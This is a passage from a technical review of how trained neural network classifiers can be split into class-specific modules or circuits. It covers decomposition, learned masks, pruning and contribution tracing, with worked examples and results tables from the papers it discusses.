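|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first example | – | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| A "0" | active | 0.8 | 0 |
| Another "0" | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| A third "0" | active | 0 | 0 |
| A "7", in the second step | active | 0.8 | −0.5 |

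When the unit is active on a "0", a positive weight becomes the smaller of its current and original values. A negative weight becomes the larger of the two, and then zero if it is still negative. Once an edge is removed for one "0", it stays removed for all later ones. A unit therefore keeps its positive weights only if it is active on every example, as in Livanos and Davidson's complete-coverage constraint. Even then, it loses its negative weights, which changes its activation on the class's own examples.

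### Overlap and accuracy

Pan and Rajan tested the method on 16 networks with one to four hidden layers of 49 units each. They used four datasets with ten classes each: handwritten digits, handwritten letters from A to J, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing.

To recombine the modules, they gave all ten the same input. If exactly one module gave a positive output, they assigned the input to that module's class. Otherwise, they chose the class whose module gave it the highest probability. They measured overlap between modules with the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which is 0 for modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones.

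The versions differ mainly in how they use the other classes' examples. Averaged over the 16 networks, the results are:

| Version | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 89.26% | – |
| Other classes first, then the class itself | 22.93% | 0.09 |
| Class first, then as many examples of other classes | 45.11% | 0.56 |
| Class first, then only a few examples of other classes | 83.58% | 0.56 |
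| Class first, then restoring only the output edges of confidently predicted classes | 88.97% | 0.57 |
| Final version, with merged outputs | 89.25% | 0.55 |

The version with the least overlap between modules processes the class's own examples last, which deletes most of what was restored using the other classes' examples. The modules' Jaccard index was below 0.1 in 13 of the 16 networks. Only two networks kept a high accuracy, 96.27% and 83.84%, and their modules had Jaccard indices of 0.45 and 0.54. The other 14 averaged about 13% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

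The final version lost an average of only 0.01 percentage points, and it matched or beat the original in nine networks. The average loss is this low largely because the four-layer letter classifier gained 3.45 points, up from 0.01 before Pan and Rajan merged the irrelevant units. Without that network, the average loss would be 0.24 points, which is still small. But the modules overlapped by 0.40 to 0.75.

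High accuracy after recombination doesn't show that the modules are good, because ten unmodified copies of the network would lose nothing at all. Let z(k) be the network's score for class k, and S the sum of all ten scores. After the outputs are merged, the module for class k compares z(k) with the average of the other nine scores:

z(k) − (S − z(k))/9 = (10·z(k) − S)/9

Since S is the same for every module, the most confident module always belongs to the class with the highest score in the original network. Recombining the modules also hides poor detectors. Suppose a picture of a 7 scores 8 for "7", 2 for "0" and −1 for each of the other digits. The "0" module wrongly detects a 0 because its score of 2 is above the average of the other nine scores, which is 0. The recombined classifier still outputs "7" because the "7" module is more confident.

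In the nine networks that lost no accuracy, an average of 33.79% of the edges were inactive, so a typical module kept about two thirds of the edges. Two modules that each kept a random two thirds would have a Jaccard index of about 0.49, while the actual average for these networks was 0.56. If the index counts the edges both modules keep, the modules were slightly more alike than random selections of the same size.

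These results suggest that classes in an ordinary trained network share many of their hidden units. Some sharing is unavoidable, because a module that has to reject a 7 needs units that respond to 7s. But the results don't rule out distinct, working modules, because the low-overlap modules came from a crude deletion rule and a better search might have found others.

### Reusing and replacing modules

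Pan and Rajan also built two-class classifiers from pairs of modules and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same two classes. When both modules came from the same network, the combined classifier was at least as accurate as the network trained from scratch in 126 of 180 pairs.

The worst result was for T-shirts and shirts, where the modules scored 52.4%, barely above chance, and the new network scored 84.7%. The T-shirt module was probably the weak one, because it did worse than the new network in eight of its nine pairs. The shirt module beat the new network when paired with similar-looking pullovers (88.0% against 86.1%) and coats (90.3% against 87.3%), so resemblance alone probably doesn't explain the low score. An average over all ten classes can easily hide one weak module.

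Modules from different networks combined less well. Pairs of one digit and one letter were on average 5.36 percentage points less accurate than new networks, and only six of 100 pairs matched the new networks' accuracy. For the digit 3 and the letter D, accuracy was 54.8%, against 99.5% for a new network. Each module had learned to reject only the other classes in its own dataset, and nothing ensures that the two networks' probabilities are on the same scale.

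Replacing a module sometimes repaired a network. Pan and Rajan trained a digit classifier with only 500 examples of the digit 5 but 6,000 of each other digit. Replacing its "5" module with one from another network raised accuracy from 96.82% to 98.66%. When there was no such defect, replacing a module from a one-layer network with one from a four-layer network lowered accuracy by 0.76 points on average.

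### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Convolutional layers need a different removal rule because they use the same weights at every position in the image, so deleting the weights of one inactive position would switch off all the others too. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, left the weights unchanged and kept a list of inactive positions for each class. They also relaxed the rule to keep a unit if even one example of the class activates it. Over nine networks, recombined modules lost an average of 1.77 points. The average Jaccard index was 0.63, but this compares each module with the whole network, so it mostly measures how much of the network a module keeps.

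Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, reusing the same units at each step. Many also use activation functions that almost never output exactly zero, so it is unclear which units count as inactive. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) instead compares each unit's average absolute activation on the target class with its average on other classes, and removes units that are less active on the target class. The original rule for removing edges made no comparison with other classes.

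Across 60 recurrent networks, splitting lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, and the modules' average Jaccard index with the whole network was between 0.75 and 0.86. In part-of-speech tagging, using the same set of units for all steps lowered accuracy by 75 to 85 points, while choosing the units separately for each step lowered it by at most 3.4 points. The average Jaccard index was 0.83 in both cases, so overlap alone is weak evidence of whether a module works.

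### Training networks to be modular

Modules from ordinary networks overlap so much that many software engineers now try to make the network modular during training. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) introduced this approach with MwT, which rewards cohesion within modules and penalizes coupling between them.

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) presents a more successful version called MODA. It adds three terms to the usual training objective, which reward similar activations for inputs of the same class, dissimilar activations for inputs of different classes, and low total activation. After training, a class's module consists of the units that are active on at least 90% of that class's examples.

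Ngo and colleagues compared MODA with MwT and two methods that split ordinary trained networks, GradSplitter and INCITE. The network was VGG16, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Accuracy is an average over tasks with two to ten of the classes, without retraining. Size and shared weights are percentages of the whole network, and the last column converts them into an approximate Jaccard index:

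| Method | Module size | Shared by two modules | Accuracy | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 52.0% | 51.0% | 73.8% | 0.96 |
| GradSplitter | 58.7% | 55.3% | 94.7% | 0.89 |
| MwT | 52.2% | 50.5% | 47.9% | 0.94 |
| MODA | 2.7% | 1.4% | 94.5% | 0.35 |

Ordinary training gave 95.2%, so MODA produced far smaller modules with little loss of accuracy. The 1.4% overlap is about half of a module, so the modules are far from completely separate. Nearly all the sharing is in the early layers. Two modules share over 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers and under 0.15% in each of the last three.

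The separation also depends on the network and the classes. When Ngo and colleagues trained ResNet18 on 100 dog breeds, each module contained 99.1% of the weights, and two modules shared practically all of them. VGG16 modules for the same breeds contained only 7.9% of the network, but two modules shared 7.4% of it. A more basic problem for someone studying an existing network is that MODA trains a new one, and the new network's modules don't show how the old one recognized dogs.

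Other training methods don't aim for one module per class. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer into 4 to 16 groups of units and let only the most active group respond to each input. On 100 classes of photographs, accuracy stayed within about one point of an ordinary network's. The groups came to handle related classes, such as dogs or vehicles, although the grouping objective did not use the labels. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned several arithmetic operations under a penalty favouring few connections. Parts extracted for addition, multiplication and squaring could perform a combined calculation without retraining, and at two penalty strengths they matched or beat the whole network.

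### A stricter test for ordinary networks

Most work on modules evaluates them by their accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that this misses differences in behavior near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input can alter the predicted class. Their test uses the 20% of inputs on which the network's top two scores are closest. To pass, the recombined modules must disagree with the original network on at most 10% of these inputs, allowing for sampling error. No two modules may have a Jaccard index above 0.5, and each must leave out at least 30% of the units.

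They used trained masks to choose each module's units, without changing the network's weights. Only one combination of network and dataset passed, which was BERT-small, a small language model, sorting texts into 14 categories. Its modules disagreed with the original network on 5.2% of the inputs, and the highest overlap between modules was 0.36. The same kind of model failed when sorting news articles into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, failed in every configuration. A pruning method that removed individual weights kept disagreement below 1%, but its modules were nearly identical, with an overlap of 0.994.

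The successful case is weaker evidence of specialization than it seems. Each module kept half the units, and two random halves have an expected Jaccard index of one third, close to the observed maximum of 0.36. The masks may have found units specific to each category, or the model may be so redundant that many different halves work. Exchanging the masks between categories would help distinguish these explanations.

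Computations that share units can still be separable. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for parts of a recurrent network whose removal harms one task and spares another, and vice versa. For two unrelated tasks in a tanh network, dividing up the units gave a separation score of 0.00, while dividing up directions in activation space gave 0.47. The tasks were therefore partly separable, though not into small sets of units.

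## Learning a mask that keeps one concept

A mask is learned with the network's weights frozen. Gradient descent, the procedure that originally trained the network, searches for a small set of units or weights that still gives the right output on the concept. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so the result is an approximation. The search is guided by the network's output from the start, whereas Pan and Rajan's method deletes weights according to which hidden units are active and only afterwards checks whether the module works.

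### How the training works

Each unit i has a score mᵢ, which can be any number. If the score is above zero, the unit stays, and otherwise it is ablated. Training adjusts the scores to minimize

error on the concept and contrast set + λ × number of units kept

where λ is the price of keeping a unit.

Converting scores to zeros and ones makes training difficult. A tiny change in a score almost never changes whether the unit stays, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The usual solution is a straight-through estimator, which runs the network with zeros and ones but replaces the conversion with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient. A common choice is the sigmoid, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), whose slope is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)).

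The "exclusive or" network, y = h1 − 2·h2, shows how this works. With both inputs on, h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y should be 0. Suppose an ablated unit takes its average value, which is 1 for h1 and 0.25 for h2. If h1 has a score of 0.5 and h2 has a score of −0.1, only h1 stays. The output is then 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the squared error is 2.25. One training step goes as follows:

1. The error changes with the output at a rate of 2 × 1.5 = 3.
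2. Keeping h1 rather than ablating it adds 1 to the output, and keeping h2 adds −2 × (1 − 0.25) = −1.5. The gradients for the two on–off switches are therefore 3 and −4.5.
3. Multiplying by the sigmoid's slope at each score (0.235 and 0.249) gives gradients of 0.71 and −1.12 for the scores.
4. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, h1's score falls to 0.43 and h2's rises to 0.01. Both units now stay, and the output is 0.

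The penalty can change which units the mask keeps. Keeping both units adds a penalty of 2λ and gives no error, while ablating both adds no penalty but gives an output of 0.5 and an error of 0.25. If λ is above 0.125, the empty subnetwork has the lowest total of penalty and error.

### Masks on weights and masks on units

A mask can also have one score per weight. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, introduced this approach to find functional modules, which are sets of weights that perform a particular task. They chose weights because two tasks can use different weights while passing through the same unit, which is then just a shared "wire". A mask on units would show only that the tasks share the unit. However, it directly identifies a concept's hidden units, and the resulting list is much shorter than a list of weights.

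In their version, a weight's score l sets the probability of keeping it, σ(l), which starts at 0.9. Each training step uses these probabilities to draw a random mask of zeros and ones, so training tries many subnetworks. At the end, a weight stays if its probability is above one half. Fractional masks would be easier to train, but they could change what the network computes by rescaling its weights.

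To set the penalty, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the network's full task. They raise the penalty until performance starts to drop, then reduce it slightly. If the penalty is too low, the mask keeps unnecessary weights, and tasks seem to share more weights than they do.

### Specialized weights, but little reuse

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different tasks, and the same weights for the same task. They first trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. With a mask trained on addition, the network scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication. On multiplication problems, the masked feed-forward network usually added instead. The two tasks still shared many weights, especially in the first and last layers.

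In a second experiment, a network had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. An efficient network would use the same hidden weights for both. The researchers trained a mask for each sum, then removed the weights that the mask had kept:

| Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
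| Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition separately for each of the two sums. To check that the method could detect shared weights, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, which made the two sums indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks for the two sums then shared nearly all of the hidden weights.

When Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers but not from the input and output layers, the network still scored about 90% on both sums. They suggest that it contained several subnetworks that could each do the addition. A trained mask therefore finds one sufficient set of weights, and the network may have others.

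They also looked for weights that serve a single class in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a control mask on all ten classes.
2. Train another mask on the same data with one class left out, using the control mask for the output layer so that the missing class keeps its connections there.
3. Test both masked networks on all ten classes.

Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple network and by almost 100% in a 110-layer ResNet. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. Without "airplane", the network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because images of all three tend to have blue backgrounds.

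Csordás and colleagues conclude that each class depends heavily on weights of its own, but their experiment probably exaggerates this. When the training data contain no dogs, every answer of "dog" is a mistake, so the training objective rewards removing weights that favor "dog", not just weights that have become unnecessary. Consistent with this, leaving out either cats or dogs improved accuracy on the other.

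### Modules for single classes

The class-removal experiment finds what a class needs by subtraction. In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) instead trained a mask for each class to decide whether a picture belongs to that class. They used the same kind of fully connected networks as Pan and Rajan. Each weight has a score, and the mask keeps the k% of weights with the highest scores.

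Their modules include a "grafting" layer that the original network lacks. It takes the masked network's outputs for all ten classes and turns them into a yes-or-no answer. Training adjusts this layer's weights along with the mask, so a module's accuracy doesn't come from the original weights alone.

Kingetsu and colleagues wanted to combine modules into small classifiers, so they encouraged overlap by penalizing the distance between each module's scores and the average scores of all the modules. With k = 10%, two completely separate modules for handwritten digits would use 20% of the network's weights. Without the penalty, two modules used 17.5% between them, so each shared about a quarter of its weights with the other. The penalty reduced the total to 12.2% and raised the shared portion to more than three quarters. The overlap between two modules therefore depends heavily on how the masks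 were trained, and is weak evidence about the network itself.

Recombining all ten modules gave results close to Pan and Rajan's. The trained masks were more accurate than Pan and Rajan's final version in two of eight networks, equal in one and less accurate in five. But each module kept only 10% of the weights, compared with about two thirds for Pan and Rajan's typical module.

To show that the modules are specialized, Kingetsu and colleagues tested each one on other digits. The module for "0" scored 98.8% at detecting zeros, but only about 44% at detecting ones. Any good zero detector would score about the same. Half the test pictures are ones, which it wrongly rejects. The other half are spread over the other nine digits, and it correctly rejects all of these except the zeros, which gives ½ × 8/9 = 44.4%. The test confirms that the modules are good detectors, but not that their weights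 have no other use.

### Can masking create a new function?

Removing parts of a network can make it compute something that the original did not. In the "exclusive or" network, deleting the weight from x2 to h1 and the weight from h2 to the output leaves y = x1. The output then depends only on whether the first input is on, which is never true of the original network. Training a mask on the concept "first input on" would produce this subnetwork, with perfect accuracy.

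The problem is worse in larger networks because they contain far more subnetworks to choose from. Csordás and colleagues and Kingetsu and colleagues discuss a 2019 paper in which Zhou and colleagues found masks that turn networks with random, untrained weights into accurate classifiers. A random network hasn't learned anything, so the function must have come from the mask. High accuracy after masking is therefore not enough to show that the trained network uses the subnetwork.

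Csordás and colleagues tested whether masking had created a new operation by applying their masks to only half of a network's layers. If it had, the masked layers probably wouldn't work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only a little in nearly every case. The exception was a very large network on the double-addition task, and a smaller version of that network behaved like the others.

Another control is to train the same kind of mask on a random network. Béna and Goodman (2021) did this in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* and found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks. So training contributed something useful, but the subnetwork could still combine those useful parts in a way that the full network never does.

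Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, showed that a mask can make a trained image classifier follow a rule that the network itself does not follow. The mask was trained to make the network label pictures of one class as an unrelated class, for example pizzas as alligators. It reached 92.9% accuracy on new pictures using 19.0% of the network's elements. Masks trained on random labels stayed near chance, at 52.5%, so the masks weren't simply memorizing pictures.

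### Class circuits in a vision transformer

Zhang then designed a circuit-extraction method that avoids rewarding invented rules. The method is part of IMPACT, a set of tests that compares ordinary networks with pruned ones, which have had weights removed to make them smaller. The main network is DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. Its 12 blocks contain 74,160 maskable elements, or nodes. About half are MLP hidden units, and the rest belong to the attention parts or carry values between parts of a block.

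For a class c, training minimizes

L(m) = average over x of CE(z(x; m), y(x)) + λ Σ σ(mᵢ)

- z(x; m) is a pair of numbers, the masked network's score for class c and its highest score for any other class.
- y(x) is 1 if the full network predicts class c for picture x, and 0 if it doesn't.
- CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error.
- The last term is a smooth count of the nodes kept.

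The target y(x) is the network's own decision, not the correct label. If the network mistakes a log for an alligator, the alligator circuit should make the same mistake. Training on correct labels would reward the circuit for correcting that mistake. One set of circuits trained on labels separated their classes better than the network they came from, with 90.4% accuracy against 82.6%.

Each ablated node takes its average activation at the same position in the picture. Each block contains LayerNorm, which rescales activations to a standard size. When most nodes are ablated, LayerNorm can amplify the few that remain, giving them a larger effect than they have in the full network. Zhang prevents this by making LayerNorm divide by at least as much as it does in the full network.

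Comparing circuit sizes is only fair if the circuits are equally faithful, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller. Zhang measures fidelity with Cohen's kappa, which is agreement with the full network corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each class, Zhang sets the target faithfulness to that of the least faithful circuit among the compared networks, then removes the lowest-scoring nodes from the other circuits as long as they still meet the target. The original network's alligator circuit, for example, shrank from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes. The average target was 0.69. If chance agreement is 50%, a circuit at that level agrees with the network on about 85% of pictures, so these circuits are only approximately sufficient.

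Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes from the original network and from versions with 70% or 90% of the weights removed and the remaining weights retrained:

| | Original | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit size (share of nodes) | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Shared core (share of nodes) | 2.66% | 2.90% | 3.11% |

The first row shows how cleanly the weights split into groups, compared with shuffled weights. Pruning made the weights much more modular, but the circuits became slightly larger. Béna and Goodman had found a similar gap between structure and function in small networks made of two groups of units. The groups specialized strongly only when very few connections linked them.

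The shared core consists of the nodes that appear in at least 90% of the class circuits. In the original network it contains 2.66% of all nodes, about 14 times the 0.19% expected from random circuits of the same sizes. More than a sixth of an average circuit consists of these nodes, which nearly every class uses. A user who wants units specific to alligators would exclude them first, even though the circuit may not work without them.

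An average circuit has about 11,000 nodes, too many to inspect one by one. In a test on 20 classes, training with twice the penalty gave circuits that were just as faithful but smaller by about 7% of the network's nodes, so the trimming step leaves more nodes than a class needs.

The exact nodes are also less certain than the circuit sizes. Two extractions with the same order of training pictures gave circuits of similar size, but the Jaccard index between their nodes was only 0.65. Csordás and colleagues found much more stable masks in a small convolutional network, where two masks for the same pair of classes had an average index of 0.93.

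### Restoring the weights inside a circuit

If a class depends on its circuit, damage to that circuit should explain a drop in the class's accuracy. Zhang tested this by removing 70% of the original network's weights without retraining, which lowered accuracy on many classes. Zhang then restored only removed weights that connect two nodes in a given class's circuit. The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the network's blocks.

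Pruning had reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the fall in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring weights from other classes' circuits, from random sets of nodes, or from outside the circuit but with similar pruning scores undid at most 42%. With a second pruning method, which removes the smallest weights, restoring a class's own circuit undid 81%.

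A simpler approach scores each weight by its importance for the class, without looking for a circuit. Weights chosen by the best such score undid 65% of the damage, while a fresh sample of weights from the circuit undid 95%.

This is the best evidence that trained masks can find parts the network actually uses. Training the masks didn't involve the pruned network, and the restored weights had to work alongside everything pruning had left in place. However, restoring one class's circuit also raised accuracy on other classes by an average of 4.1 percentage points, as expected from the shared core, so the result doesn't show that the circuits are exclusive to their classes.

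### Networks trained with sparse weights

Pruning an existing network did not make its circuits smaller, but training a network with few nonzero weights may do so. Zhang discusses work by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero. On simple next-token prediction tasks, the smallest circuits that performed well enough had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models of similar overall quality.

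The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they count different things. Zhang's pruned circuits also had three to nine times fewer weights than the original circuits, because the pruned networks had fewer weights everywhere, but they had no fewer nodes. A count of edges alone can't show whether a sparse model uses fewer units for a task.

Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights lets a network organize its computation around the few connections it has, while pruning removes connections from a computation that is already organized. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this, but Zhang has not done so. As with MODA, that training would produce a new network rather than explain an existing one.

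### Class-specific masks learned during training

Another way to get specialized subnetworks is to learn the masks and the weights in the same process. Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026), in *Routing the Lottery*, build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can learn the task on its own. They look for a separate subnetwork for each class:

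1. Start from a random network and train it briefly on one class.
2. Remove some of the weights closest to zero from that class's mask, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values.
3. Do the same for every class, and repeat until each mask is small enough.
4. Train all the subnetworks together, with each class's pictures changing only the weights in its own mask.

On CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the weights removed, the subnetworks recognized 82% of the pictures in their own class, compared with 48% for a network with one mask for all classes. But their precision was lower, as only 28% of the pictures they assigned to their class belonged to it, compared with 48% for the single mask.

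Stefański and colleagues describe the low precision as a trade-off for higher recall. It may also come from training each subnetwork only on pictures of its own class, which does little to make a dog subnetwork, for example, reject cats.

The masks had an average Jaccard index of about 0.86 in the early layers and 0.31 in the deep layers. In the deep layers, masks for related animals overlapped slightly more than masks for unrelated classes. Removing more than 70 to 80% of the weights made the CIFAR-10 masks suddenly more alike, and accuracy fell sharply at about the same point. A user could therefore watch the overlap to detect excessive pruning without labelled test pictures.

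### Masks that remove a bias

A mask can also remove a concept. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) uses masks on whole units to make a network rely less on a misleading feature. In one of its datasets, the background color matches the digit in 99% of the training pictures, so a network can learn to identify digits by color instead of shape. The test pictures have no such link between color and digit.

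Their method, BISE, freezes the network and trains a mask so that the masked network classifies the training pictures correctly and the bias is hard to detect. The training gives extra weight to the rare pictures where the color doesn't match. A separate classifier predicts the color from the masked network's last internal layer, and the loss penalizes the mask when the prediction is correct.

| Dataset and bias | Training pictures that fit the bias | Original accuracy | Accuracy with mask |
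|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, background color | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| Digits, background color | 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% |
| Objects, type of image corruption | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| Objects, type of image corruption | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Digits, two background colors | not given | 58.2% | 60.3% |

The masks often work well without changing any weights, but they fail on the harder object dataset when the bias is very strong, and they hardly help with two biases at once. In the test on colored digits, removing random units, or those with the smallest weights, never improved on the original network.

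Most of the improvement there came from the extra weight on rare pictures, which alone gave 96.0% accuracy. Adding the bias penalty raised accuracy to 96.1%, but its main effect was to remove slightly more of the network. This makes it doubtful that the removed units are specifically "color units", and De Moura Matos and colleagues don't test what those units respond to.

Masking may create a new function, but that matters less here because the goal is a network that behaves differently from the original. If accuracy on unbiased pictures improves, the mask works. But the improvement doesn't show that the original network already had a separate, unbiased way of recognizing digits.

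## Tracing contributions from layer to layer

Tracing methods run the whole network on some inputs, calculate how much each unit contributed to an output, and keep the largest contributors in each layer. Most start at the score for a class and work backwards. Some also score the connections between layers and select among those too. Training a mask instead searches for a combination of units that gives the right output, so it can assemble a function that the full network never performs.

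### A two-layer example

Suppose a dog classifier has three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. On a picture of a dog in a field, the grass unit has an activation of 10, the ear unit 3 and the fur unit 4. The rest of the network computes:

- lawn = grass + 0.5 × fur = 12
- head = 0.1 × grass + ear + 0.5 × fur = 6
- dog score = 0.1 × lawn + 2 × head = 13.2

Multiplying each activation by the connection's weight gives the contributions:

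| Earlier unit | To lawn | To head | To dog score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 | 1 | – |
| Ear | 0 | 3 | – |
| Fur | 2 | 2 | – |
| Lawn | – | – | 1.2 |
| Head | – | – | 12 |

Keeping the most active unit in each layer gives the path grass → lawn → dog. Ranking by contribution starts at the dog score, where the head unit contributes 12 and the lawn unit only 1.2. The largest contributor to the head unit is the ear unit, so the path is ear → head → dog. The two paths have no connection in common. If we keep only one path's connections, the dog score is 1 with the grass path and 6 with the ear path.

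### Critical paths for single classes

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for one path per class in a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each channel by multiplying two numbers:

- The mean absolute activation is the channel's average activation on pictures of the class, ignoring signs.
- The contribution index is the sum of the absolute gradients of the class's score with respect to the channel's activations.

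In each of the last six convolutional layers, they kept the 52 highest-scoring of the 512 channels, about 10%. They kept the earlier layers whole because those layers mostly detect colors and edges that every class needs. They also set the biases of the output layer to zero but didn't retrain the network.

Each path then worked as a yes-or-no detector for its class. On average, a path accepted 98.6% of the pictures in its own class and 11.0% of the others. The cat path did worst on its own class, missing 5% of cats. Keeping less than 10% of the channels could sharply reduce accuracy.

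With a false positive rate of 11%, only about half of the pictures a path accepts would belong to its class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so out of 100 pictures, a path would accept about 9.9 of the 10 in its class and 9.9 of the other 90.

The score does not account for sign, so a channel that lowers the cat score can rank as highly as one that raises it. It also multiplies two averages, so a channel that is active on some cat pictures and influential on others can get a high score without contributing to any of them. Yu and colleagues describe the paths of different classes as almost exclusive, but they support this with activation patterns and visualizations instead of counting the shared channels.

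### Pruned paths and dead units

Pruning methods look for the smallest set of units that preserves a network's response to a picture. Wang and colleagues used one to remove about 87% of VGG16 while keeping its prediction intact. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) later pointed out that a path found this way can reproduce the network's response without containing the units that originally produced it.

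The problem is that removing an active unit can turn on a "dead" one, meaning a unit whose activation on the picture is zero. Suppose units a and b both have an activation of 3, and the next layer computes c = ReLU(a − b) = 0 and d = b = 3. The output is c + d = 3. Removing b turns d off but raises c to 3, so the output is still 3. The path through a and c therefore gives the right response, although c was dead in the full network and removing a from the full network would have changed nothing.

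To show how badly pruning can go wrong, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately poor algorithm that repeatedly removes the active unit with the smallest estimated effect on the output but never removes a dead unit. They ran it on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the units. About 69% of the units it kept had originally been dead.

Wang and colleagues' method, which gives each unit an adjustable gate and penalizes open gates, did much better, but about 8% of its units had also been dead. That figure is for gates that all start at 1, as in the original method. With random starting values, the paths drifted further from the originally active units. Learned masks have a similar objective, so they could have the same problem.

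To fix this, Khakzar and colleagues rank units by their contribution in the full network. One score is the absolute value of a unit's activation times its gradient. The other uses integrated gradients, which multiplies a unit's activation by its average gradient as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. Both scores are zero for a dead unit. Contributions from different layers are comparable, so a single ranking can cover the whole network.

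They also generated pictures that maximize the network's response when only 2% of its units are available. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based paths produced recognizable figs, while the pruned paths produced something close to noise, except those from Wang and colleagues' method with gates starting at 1.

The absence of dead units from the contribution-based paths isn't independent evidence for those paths, because the scores guarantee it. The result also depends on treating zero as the neutral value. In the "exclusive or" network, h2 is dead when exactly one input is on, so its contribution relative to zero is zero. Relative to its average of 0.25, however, h2's value of zero raises the output by 0.5. Explaining why a network did not detect a cat may require the cat units that stayed inactive.

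### Critical decision paths

A single picture's path is useful for studying a concept only if other pictures of the concept have similar paths. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do, while looking for a way to judge how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a network.

They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the predicted class and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. In the two-layer example, a simple version divides the dog score of 13.2 into 12 for the head unit and 1.2 for the lawn unit. It then divides the head unit's 12 among ear, fur and grass in the ratio 3:2:1, and the lawn unit's 1.2 between grass and fur in the ratio 5:1. The first layer's relevances are 6 for ear, 4.2 for fur and 3 for grass, which add up to the dog score of 13.2.

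A critical decision path contains just enough of the most relevant units in each layer for their total relevance to exceed α times the class's score. If α is 0.7, the threshold in the example is 9.24, and the path contains the head unit in the second layer and the ear and fur units in the first.

Xie and colleagues extracted a path for every training picture. They then set the path's units to zero and checked whether the predicted class changed, and did the same for all the units outside the path. They also compared the paths of different pictures by their average Jaccard index across layers. The table uses the value of α that they chose for each network:

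| Network and dataset | Units in path | Predictions changed without path | Predictions changed with only path | Similarity within class | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer network, digits | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
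| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The fourth column shows the more impressive result, because keeping only 18% of VGG16's units and still getting almost every CIFAR-10 prediction right requires choosing the right units. Removing 41% of the units in every layer would probably change most predictions even if the units were chosen at random, and Xie and colleagues don't include a comparison with random removal.

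Paths are more alike within a class than between classes, but paths from different classes still overlap. VGG16 paths from different CIFAR-10 classes have a Jaccard index of 0.32, whereas two random paths that each contain 17.9% of the units would have an index of about 0.10. Many units therefore contribute to several classes.

The units in a path can also compensate for each other's removal. In the 12-layer network, removing the most relevant fifth of each path changed only 9.1% of predictions, although removing the whole path changed all of them. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, removing the most relevant fifth changed 97.9%.

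Xie and colleagues divide a class's paths into clusters and merge each cluster into one path, keeping the units that appear in more than a chosen share of the cluster's paths. In the 12-layer network, they used seven clusters per class and a share of 90%. The merged paths contained 5.4% of the units. Removing a merged path changed 98.2% of the predictions in its cluster, while removing all the other units changed 1.6%. With a single merged path per class, the paths contained 4.1% of the units, removing one changed 90.9% of the predictions, and removing all the other units changed 2.4%.

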